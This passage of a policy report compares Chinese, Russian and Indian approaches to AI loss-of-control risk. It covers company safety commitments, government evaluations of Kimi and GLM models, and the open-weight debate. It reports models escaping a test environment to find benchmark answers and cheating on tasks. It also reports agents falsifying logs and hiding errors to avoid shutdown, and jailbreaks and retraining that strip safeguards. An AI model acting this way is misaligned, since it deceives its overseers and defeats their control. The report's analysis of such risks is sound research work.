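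The remedies are mild by comparison. Qing Yuan wants shared tools for detecting risks, safety red lines, room for industry to experiment and aid for developing countries, but does not ask anyone to slow down. Cooperation would begin with subjects that are not very sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Work on the danger that the author finds most alarming would therefore come later. Qing Yuan blames the lack of trust on unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, and says this makes progress hard in several fields, including joint risk assessment.

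Under the four grades, the essay is another public statement, but it is also a message to officials. It lets a provincial leader or a standards committee raise the survival of humanity as a concern without seeming to follow a foreign fashion. This matters because only two months earlier the official line had dismissed American warnings as fearmongering.

### Sceptical and trusting readings

A sceptic would say that Beijing has sacrificed little so far. China has not given up a model or a capability for fear of losing control of AI, and it has not opened a laboratory to foreign inspectors. Xi gave his warning in a speech in which he also attacked the overuse of national security and launched a China-led world body for AI. It helped his standing with governments that want a responsible alternative to Washington. When the American companies asked for a slower pace in September, the state newspaper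 *Global Times* called it a "Cold War" tactic. Xi also promised to continue the free release of model weights, the area where China would lose most by holding back. Phoenix reports that Chinese open models had 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, ahead of the American share of 15.8%.

The case that Beijing's concern is sincere starts with documents that few foreigners were likely to notice. A technical committee was already writing about self-replicating AI in 2024, when Chinese models were less advanced and Beijing had less need to reassure anyone about them. Descriptions of the scenario have since become more detailed, and the warnings have come from increasingly senior levels. If Beijing used the subject only for diplomacy, it would have had little reason to include circuit breakers in guidance for its own standards writers, or to tell Chinese developers of AI agents to build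 ways of blocking their products. Its hostility to a slowdown is also compatible with believing in the danger, since a slowdown would preserve its rival's lead.

The documents support the view that people who write Chinese AI policy take loss of control seriously, but they do not show that the leadership would sacrifice much to prevent it. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice. Since then, its rhetoric has shifted toward risk more than its practice has.

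Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict open models, but she warns that the motive would be unclear, because Beijing also wants to keep know-how from leaking abroad. The AI law would give clearer evidence of whether China is acting on concerns about losing control. If it requires companies to test models that they use only in-house, or lets the State Council halt a training run, China will have accepted a burden that neither censorship nor trade policy explains. A law that covers only services offered to the public would place no new limits on the laboratories.

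## What Chinese AI companies do about safety

Chinese law places few limits on what a developer does with a model before release, so the companies decide most of what happens in their own laboratories. A company's own fears show mainly in the steps it takes beyond what the law requires, because obeying a censorship rule is evidence of what the state fears. The main developers are Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China.

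### The commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. The companies promised to set up teams and procedures for managing risk, to test models before release with "red teams" that play the attacker, and to protect their data and infrastructure. They also promised to disclose what their models can and cannot do, and to support research on frontier safety.

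The commitments do not specify a level of danger at which a company must stop. Zhipu (now Z.ai) had accepted a stricter pledge in May 2024, when it joined mostly Western companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each signatory agreed to define the risks it would not tolerate, hold back any model it could not keep below that limit, and publish a framework explaining how it would do this by the Paris summit of February 2025. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of company grades published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, recorded in July 2026 that Z.ai still had no published framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either.

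The alliance cannot fine a signatory or delay its product. The closest thing to a check is CAICT's own testing, such as its 2025 trial of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to AI Safety in China. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7% of the time. CAICT published these results eleven months after the companies had promised rigorous testing, but it assessed the models and did not report whether each company had kept its promise. On the four-grade scale, the commitments are a public statement, and they become a policy only where a company has built the teams and procedures.

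### Yellow lines and red lines

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains models, and the consultancy Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework does include stopping points. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

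Test results put each model in one of three zones. A developer may release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, while a yellow-zone model needs extra safeguards and specific authorisation. The developer should restrict the deployment, or even the development, of a red-zone model. Assessors consider the model's abilities, the setting in which it will run, and who or what might cause harm. A model that can copy itself is less worrying on a sealed test server than as an agent with the password to a company's cloud account.

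Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported the laboratory's first round of tests, which covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between systems. No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, entered the yellow zone for self-replication or deception. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reported a second round, which covered only five areas but used harder cyberattack scenarios. It also looked at "mis-evolution", in which an agent's behaviour worsens as it adds to its own memory and tools.

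These results quickly went out of date. In a separate 2025 study by the laboratory and two partners, seven frontier models could exploit some individual flaws but did much worse on networks of several machines. None got past real defences such as a web firewall. By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 could sometimes carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without help, although that network had no active defenders.

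No company has to use the framework. Zhipu has come closest to adopting it, by writing a companion to it with Concordia for models whose weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to set lower danger thresholds for these models, because an attacker can strip out the safeguards, and to suspend the release of any model in the red zone. This advice doesn't bind Zhipu, and it doesn't replace the company framework promised in Seoul.

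### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rare case where we can measure what a Chinese developer gave up for safety. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing it on 23 October 2026, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The company said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without the cuts and tested both in-house on exploiting real software flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

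Without the cuts, the new model would have improved on K3 by 57.2 points. It improved by 47.7 instead, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain. The cuts also put the model behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, when it would otherwise have ranked first among Chinese open models on this test.

The cuts probably did Moonshot little commercial harm. Many customers want a model that writes software, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot could also expect some benefit from looking responsible. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) placed the announcement amid growing fears that autonomous AI would accelerate hacking. Moonshot may therefore have sacrificed too little for the cuts to count as a costly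 signal. They are still better evidence than a pledge, because Moonshot gave up a measurable ability and published the figure.

Moonshot's stated worry was misuse by people. But skill at breaking into computers would also help a system escape its operators, and K3 had already escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Removing attack material reduces both dangers a little.

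Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Until then it could screen requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Now only the safeguards inside the weights remain, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than most safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without such material resisted malicious retraining far better than models to which developers had added safeguards afterwards. Retraining a model on a small number of harmful examples can undo its training to refuse requests. Researchers have also defeated leading "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove a subject from a model, by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

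Moonshot's filter is probably weaker than those in the studies. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, so the filter seems to affect only the later training and leave K3's existing knowledge of hacking intact. An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge by retraining the model or giving it access to a library of attack code. Even with the filter, the model can still solve 81% of tasks. The main remaining obstacle is size. A model with nearly three trillion parameters needs expensive hardware, which stops an amateur working alone but not a state or a well-funded gang.

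### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 rather than reduce the model's abilities. When it announced the model in August 2026, it cited the danger of misuse and at first gave access only to security partners it had vetted. It published the weights on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation. A Concordia researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

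The licence is a weaker safety measure. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a user must pass a security review only if it has annual revenue above $10 billion and wants to offer the model to others as a service. The review would therefore apply to large cloud companies but never to criminals, and it looks more like protection for Zhipu's own business.

Outside testers found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was highly capable but had weak safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but testers with no such interest also found the model highly capable. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*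 (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's. The security company Irregular saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, violate its instructions, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Violating its instructions bears more directly on control, because nobody had told the model to cheat.

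### Government tests of Chinese models

The most detailed outside evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model, which is the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and ran it on its own servers. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards taking over a machine when given 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

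CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards separately. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers added a publicly available jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's rules. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack step by step without a stated criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. It did best at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded.

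*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the British and American institutes. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the best models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

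Chinese developers can train a model to refuse when the law requires it. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was censored in Chinese about as heavily as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The lack of refusals on hacking tasks is therefore better explained by the developers' priorities than by their skill. The US government has an interest in results that make Chinese models look bad, but any other laboratory can repeat the tests because the weights are published.

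### Chinese and American companies on the same scale

The Future of Life Institute's index uses 37 indicators in six areas, and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven independent experts, including Zeng Yi from China, graded nine companies. Four of the areas bear most closely on loss of control:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
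| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

Moonshot is absent from the ranking. The three leading American developers finished well ahead, but Z.ai and Alibaba placed above Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral. The reviewers credited much of the Chinese companies' score for safety frameworks to Chinese regulation and little to the companies' own leadership. They described the companies' reliance on government guidance about extreme risks as "complete passivity". They also criticised the leading American developers, which have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model comes close to a red line.

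The grades depend on what companies disclose as much as on what they do. A company that tests for deception but doesn't publish the results looks the same as one that never tests. The institute acknowledges this limit. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire. One indicator also rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, a cause the institute itself promotes.

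### Tests for deception and resistance to shutdown

Chinese companies publish little on whether their models deceive people or resist being switched off. All three Chinese companies in the index got an F for risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself without permission. Z.ai published no results of its own on safeguards, cyber skills or the security of agents with GLM-5.2, and CAISI supplied results instead. According to the index, Alibaba discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

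Among American companies, Anthropic gets credit for solid tests of whether its models scheme (pursue hidden aims) and whether they can do AI research unaided. OpenAI leads on the breadth of its tests and its use of outside testers. Google DeepMind's safety framework now covers misalignment and the use of models inside the company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American model evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with published policies on catastrophic risk, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but no company from mainland China. Publication lets outsiders see what a company tested and where it fell short, but it has not made the American leaders safe, and none of them got better than D+ for existential safety.

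Chinese universities and institutes do publish such tests. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia's newsletter, describes a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telephone company China Mobile. The researchers gave ten frontier models tasks they could complete only by doing something harmful. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time. The prospect of shutdown was one trigger, leading agents to falsify logs and hide errors to keep running. Better reasoning did not reduce the rate of misbehavior, but it shifted the behavior from strategic deception to open rule-breaking that the agent justified to itself.

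A team at Fudan University in Shanghai found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised what they were doing as legitimate work. The two studies differ on whether more capable models hide more of their behavior, perhaps because they used different test environments. The 65% figure comes from dilemmas with no honest way to finish the task, so it is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Still, Chinese developers could run the same tests on their own models and publish the results before release.

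### The dispute over open weights

The first argument against publishing weights is that nobody can recall them. If K3.1 Pro turned out to hide its errors, Moonshot could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone install it and would not know who was running the old one. Public weights also remove an obstacle for a system that tries to escape, because an agent built on an open model can download a copy of itself, while a closed model has to steal its own weights before it can run on outside computers.

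One skilled person can make an unsafe model available to many others. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with cyber skills close to those of the leading models soon after Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. OpenAI sells closed models, so his warning also suits its business.

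Defenders of open weights reply that keeping weights secret also removes scrutiny. Some research on why models behave as they do needs direct access to their parameters, and outsiders can check a developer's claims on a copy the company does not control. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Alibaba's open Qwen models and Meta's Llama to build AgentDoG, a monitor that flags unsafe behaviour by agents and traces its cause. Open weights let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and give countries without a frontier developer access that no foreign company can switch off. Defenders also point out that open models are rarely the most dangerous ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 lags behind the frontier, which leaves time to prepare. Anthropic's partners, for example, used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000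 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI's agents carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, and investigators used an open model to help investigate it.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their advice because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. That is a fair description of the record so far, but three of them are from a company that publishes its models' weights. They also accept that nobody can retract an open model and that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous tendency before release and be unable to correct it everywhere afterwards. Even if open weights don't make a model more likely to escape, they could make the damage harder to contain.

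Tse and colleagues propose that precautions depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model far behind them would need only light checks, while one that surpassed them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and monitoring after release. They also want developers to retrain a model to be as dangerous as possible before publishing it, since someone else may do so later. They cite a third version of the state's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, which asks developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses, though such terms are hard to enforce once people run the model on their own computers. A staged release gives the developer more control because it can still stop partway. Zhipu had that option during a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3, but chose to complete the release.

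## How Russia sees the danger

Published Chinese models suit Russia partly because no foreign supplier can switch them off. Vladimir Putin has warned for years about depending on foreign suppliers in this way. He has also said that AI now makes some decisions by itself, which is closer to what safety researchers mean by loss of control, but he has proposed much less to deal with that than to reduce dependence.

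### The foreign button

On 26 November 2026 Putin spoke in Moscow at AI Journey, the bank Sber's yearly conference. Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026) quotes him as saying that Russia must not get into a situation where outsiders "press a button, and everything stops working". He considered it no less dangerous that outsiders might start using a program "covertly and in their own interests". He recalled that foreign partners had once simply left and put Russian enterprises in a difficult position.

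He presumably meant the Western companies that pulled out after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP all suspended new sales in Russia within two weeks. AI rented over the internet makes this old problem worse, because a factory can lose access the same day the supplier leaves, whereas it can often keep using its copy of ordinary software without updates.

Putin also objects to the cultural influence of foreign AI. He told the conference that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly passes them on to millions of users. This part of his message hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (Reuters, 2023) reported his complaint that some Western search systems and models ignored or "cancelled" Russian language and culture. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reported that he called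 homegrown models vital to sovereignty because language models can influence the views of entire nations.

Putin's remedy is for Russia to control its own models. In November he said that Russians "need to determine the requirements for safety, quality and behavior" of these models themselves, according to the English version of Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). Requirements for behaviour could in principle include a test of whether a model deceives its operators, but Putin's concern in this passage was who should set them. His other proposals dealt mainly with supply. He wanted more Russian training data, more data centres, and nuclear power plants to run them.

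Building models at home would protect Russia from a supplier in California, but it would not make the models easier to control. A Russian model could hide errors or resist correction just as an American one could. Home production ensures that the people with the off-switch are in Russia, which helps if the model can be stopped. It also gives the Russian government a reason to turn away foreign inspectors, because a state that insists on setting its own safety requirements is unlikely to let a rival check them.

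### What Putin said at Valdai

Putin came closer to discussing loss of control on 1 October 2026, at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, a forum for Russian and foreign policy experts. He said that AI already makes a decision itself, based on "its own understanding of what is expedient", and that this applies to both civilian and military uses. The Russian wording, given in Prime's *Путин предупредил о рисках использования ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), refers to "a case" in the singular and does not identify it. The description would fit the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that July, but also a drone that picked its own target.

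Putin added that algorithms would take on more and more responsibility as the technology spread, and that nobody can stop technical progress. Xi had said in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control. Putin described the transfer of decisions to machines more as a fact that people have to prepare for.

In the speech, Putin called the limits on using AI in the sphere of *bezopasnost* "a question of humanity's survival". Like *anquan*, *bezopasnost* can mean either safety or security, so a translator could turn this into a warning about AI safety. But Putin was talking about war, according to Life.ru's *Искусственный интеллект на поле боя может решить судьбу человечества* (2026). He argued that AI makes weapons more effective and conflicts more destructive, and asked how the world could still keep war within humanitarian limits. The Chinese journal *Qiushi* also mentioned human survival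 six weeks later, but in a discussion of an AI with goals of its own.

Putin also warned in the speech about people who use AI to make everyone alike, a danger that involves AI doing exactly what its owners want. He cited experts who fear this and said that such "digital totalitarianism" would be as gloomy and inhuman as the totalitarian societies of the past (Замахина, 2026, *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма*).

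Putin also said it would be "very good" to work out rules for AI in time, in the interests of all humanity, according to RT's *Путин: миру нужно своевременно выработать правила использования ИИ* (2026). He wanted countries to have an honest, professional discussion about modern methods of warfare. But in such discussions in Geneva, Russian diplomats oppose a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Limits for AI agents

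At AI Journey, eight weeks after Valdai, Putin described AI agents as a powerful tool that people can use to create or to do harm, including in war. He warned that AI with unrestricted access to information systems can greatly magnify human mistakes and malicious acts, according to Life.ru's *Путин предупредил о способности ИИ усиливать ошибки и злой умысел людей* (2026). In this account, the mistakes and bad intentions come from people, and the agent makes the consequences worse.

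The immediate reason for concern was a wave of cyberattacks. Putin said that incidents involving AI had multiplied around the world and that specialists were calling the previous month "black October" (Рутковская, 2026, *Путин: наблюдается рост инцидентов с использованием ИИ*). Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, had used the same phrase. He said neural networks had made it much easier to find software vulnerabilities.

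However, one of Putin's proposals would also help against an agent that misbehaves without anyone intending harm. He said that Russia should limit the powers of AI agents and specify what they must not do without human supervision, according to Москва 24's *Путин предложил предусмотреть на смартфонах окно выбора с вариантами моделей ИИ* (2026). Such a rule might, for example, forbid an agent to make a large payment or change a power station's settings until a person approves it. The rule would probably be popular, since 80% of Russians said in a survey that AI should help people in important matters such as medicine or finance but not decide for them, according to Луцюк's *Путин предупредил о связанных с искусственным интеллектом рисках* (2026).

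The proposal is so far only a public statement. Anyone drafting a rule from it would have a reason to keep the restrictions light, because Putin opposed excessive prohibitions in the same speech and said that attempts to block the technology could not succeed. The rule would also have to cover agents that companies use internally, or it would have the same gap as China's Interim Measures.

### "Ruler of the world"

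On 1 September 2017, Putin told schoolchildren that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Foreign writers on Russian AI often start with this remark. It is usually quoted without his other comments from the same talk, in which he warned of threats that are hard to predict, said that nobody should have a monopoly, and promised that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge as it does with nuclear technology. In 2019 he changed the claim slightly, saying that whoever held a monopoly in AI would rule the world.

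In November 2026, however, he said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, because a country also needs people and autonomous systems to work well together. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) presented this as a revision of his earlier claim. He also said that the most advanced models are increasingly expensive, that their commercial success is not assured, and that the banks financing them are taking a risk.

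Russia cannot legally buy the best chips or make them itself, so Putin has good reason to say that having the best model isn't decisive. He may also believe it. Wide use of a slightly older model could do more for an economy than the best model in a few laboratories. But his new view is poor evidence of caution about AI, because he questioned the value of the most advanced models on grounds of cost and usefulness, and he still wanted Russia at the forefront of the technology.

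### The national strategy and its revisions

The original text of Russia's National AI Development Strategy, from October 2019, briefly discusses "strong" AI, meaning a system that can think and adapt across many tasks as a person does. It calls creating such a system a difficult scientific problem and says that success could have both negative and positive consequences because of the social and technological changes it would bring. The strategy's principles include technological sovereignty and safety. It explains safety as a ban on using AI to harm people deliberately and a duty to reduce the risk of other bad results.

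Putin approved a revised version of the strategy by decree in February 2024, which took account of large generative models and raised Russia's targets for computing power. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said the aim was that Russia must become a global leader in both creating AI and applying it widely. He was speaking at an AI Journey session described by HSE, a Moscow university that carries out AI research, and said the strategy runs until 2030.

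At AI Journey in 2026, Putin proposed updating the strategy again, this time to cover the period to 2036, according to Шилова (2026), in *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта»*. The new text will help show how seriously he takes the concern in his Valdai speech that AI acts on its own understanding of what is expedient. If he considers this a serious problem, the strategy should make a ministry responsible for dealing with it.

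Putin has so far set up bodies to lead and coordinate AI development rather than to manage its dangers. In November 2025 he ordered the creation of a headquarters to lead the AI industry. KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025) explains that an existing analytical centre under the digital ministry did not have enough administrative power. On 10 April 2026 he announced a commission to develop the country's AI strategy and coordinate the work, according to *Putin announced the establishment of a committee* (2026). At the same Kremlin meeting he demanded that products be as sovereign as possible and linked AI to national defence.

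### The ethics code and the law

The Russian document that deals most directly with runaway AI is the AI Ethics Code, an industry code that Sber, Yandex and other members of Russia's AI Alliance signed in Moscow in October 2021 with the government's support. One provision covers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes a better version of itself, which then does the same. It recommends that developers cooperate to identify how somebody might create strong AI and to prevent the threats from it, and it says the state should control the use of strong AI. The code also calls for human supervision of AI systems.

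This was three years before China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, so Russian companies and officials knew of the idea early. But the code is voluntary, and the provision contains no test, threshold or duty to stop. The code also applies only to civilian systems, which excludes all weapons. On the four-grade scale, it is a public statement, like the commitments Chinese companies made in 2024.

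Binding Russian law deals with other matters. A 2020 law lets the government suspend ordinary rules so that companies can test new technology, including driverless vehicles, under supervision. These trials limit where a machine may operate, but their main purpose is to help bring the technology into use. The new law on domestic models is meant to reduce dependence on foreigners. If Putin's limits on agents became law with penalties, they would be the first clear case in Russia of a binding rule on AI that acts without a person.

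### Safety work at Sber and Yandex

Russia's two main AI developers, Sber and Yandex, publish material on AI security, mostly about attackers. Sber has issued a catalogue of cybersecurity threats to AI models. In 2025, Yandex's cloud business published a guide to protecting AI agents from threats such as hidden instructions that make them leak data. Such protections also help keep agents under control, since an agent with few permissions can do less damage whatever the reason for its behaviour. But neither document reports whether GigaChat or YandexGPT deceives users, copies itself or avoids shutdown when tested.

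Outsiders have little basis for comparing Russian companies with others. The Future of Life Institute's index includes no Russian company. None signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul either, though Russia's political isolation may explain this as much as the companies' own wishes. Sber publishes the weights of some of its models, so foreign researchers could run the missing tests themselves. They have less reason to test Russian models than Kimi or GLM, because the Russian models are further from the frontier.

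Russia also has no well-known counterpart to China's CnAISDA or Britain's AI Security Institute. The nearest public example is probably the centre for trusted AI at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Ivannikov Institute for System Programming in Moscow. The centre opened in 2021 and studies attacks on models and weaknesses in the software that developers use to build them. This research concerns reliability, and only some of it would help with a system that works against its operators. Other Russian groups, such as a university team or a secret state laboratory, could be studying loss of control without much publicity.

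### Autonomous functions in Russian drones

The war in Ukraine gives Russia a strong motive to hand decisions to machines. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio, and both armies jam radio signals. A drone that can navigate or finish an attack by itself is still useful when it loses the signal. The evidence below comes mostly from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who study wreckage closely but have an interest in showing foreign governments how dangerous Russian weapons are.

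**Human-guided drones.** A pilot with a video headset flies the drone into the target. Since 2024 Russian units have used many drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the picture and the commands. The fibre cannot be jammed, so these drones do not need autonomy to overcome radio jamming. In 2025 Ukrainian specialists also found that some Geran drones, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed, carried cameras and radio links that let an operator steer them in flight.

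**Partly autonomous drones.** The ordinary Geran drone flies hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that people entered before launch. Nobody steers it, but it does not select its target, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. With some other drones, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen and the software steers the drone towards it for the last stretch, even if the link fails. Footage from 2023 appeared to show the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, locking on to targets like this. Nobody can tell from the footage whether a person or the software had chosen the target.

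The clearest example of a fully autonomous drone is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, described in June 2025. HUR said the drone, used in the Sumy region, can search for and select targets on its own. It finds its way by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, and it carries a small computer with an American Nvidia processor. Ukrainian officials reported a similar processor in a new version of the Shahed drone that month.

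The V2U would be an autonomous weapon if it attacks targets it has selected without human approval. HUR's examination of captured drones is good evidence that Russia built and used hardware for this purpose, but weaker evidence of how often, or how well, the software chose targets. These reports are also a year and a half old, and both sides change their drones every few months. The safest conclusion is that by mid-2025 Russia was using at least one drone designed to choose targets, while people still guided or aimed most of the others.

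The Nvidia processors are awkward for Putin's policy of sovereignty because Russia's most autonomous drone depended on a chip from the United States, the country whose button he fears. *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (www1.ru, 2026) reports a demand at the Kremlin meeting in April 2026 that Russia develop and train its basic models without foreign algorithm libraries. For the army, sovereignty and autonomy are therefore part of the same programme. Neither the ethics code nor the limits Putin has proposed for agents is known to restrict that programme.

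### Indifference or different priorities

One reading of this record is that Russia's leaders do not share the fear of runaway AI. Nearly all the dangers that Putin describes come from people, such as a foreign supplier, a hacker, a propagandist or an enemy general. He regards progress as unstoppable and warns against too many prohibitions. His government requires companies to answer to the state for the sovereignty of their models, but not to test for loss of control. Russia's army is using a weapon that lets software choose the target.

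The other reading is that Russia's leaders understand the danger but put sovereignty and the war first. Officials wrote in 2019 that strong AI could have bad consequences, and companies signed a provision about it in 2021, when few governments discussed the subject. At Valdai, Putin described AI that makes its own decisions, without anyone misusing it. Within two months, he called for keeping unsupervised agents from taking some actions. A leader who saw AI only as a tool that people control would have had little reason to say either thing.

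The second reading fits Putin's words somewhat better, but even on that reading his concern is slight. Russia's spending on domestic models does not settle which reading is right, because fear of foreign control fully explains it. The spending is not very strong evidence even of that fear. Sanctions already keep the best American chips and many American services out of Russia, so it gives up less by rejecting them than India or Brazil would.

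Russia's lag may also partly explain its silence, much as Xiaomeng Lu argued about China in earlier years. Russia's models are so far from the frontier that its government may consider an escape from a Russian laboratory unlikely. Russia still has reason to worry, because its companies already run Chinese open-weight models, and an agent that escapes from a foreign laboratory could reach Russian computers too.

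The proposed limits on agents are the best chance to see which of the two readings is right. If they applied only to foreign services, the concern would again be sovereignty. If they also required Sber to keep a person in charge of the agents that help build its next model, Russia would be accepting a burden that neither concern about the foreign button nor the war explains.

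## India, South Korea, the Gulf states and other developers

Like Putin, officials in some US allies worry that a supplier could cut off access to AI. In August 2026 Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy, warned that US export controls on the most advanced models could return at any time. He cited Washington's June restriction on Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). A month earlier, Japan's government had resolved to avoid excessive dependence on any one country or company (*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, 2026).

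The countries outside the two largest AI powers share this worry but have little else in common. India's first priority is cheap access to AI, while South Korea and Japan are drafting obligations for the developers of the most capable models. The Gulf monarchies buy American chips under conditions set by the United States. Israel and Turkey sell weapons with autonomous functions.

### India's guidelines

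In November 2025, India's electronics and IT ministry released the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee it had set up. One of their seven principles, or *sutras*, is "innovation over restraint", which means that responsible innovation takes priority over caution, other things being equal. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage. The guidelines rely on existing law, such as the rules on data protection and consumer rights, and on voluntary commitments that regulators may later make compulsory.

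In its guidelines, the committee lists loss of control as one of six categories of risk and says it could disrupt public order and safety. It puts lethal autonomous weapons in a separate category, national security, although diplomats often mix the two dangers. It also warns that advanced systems may develop covert ways of communicating with one another.

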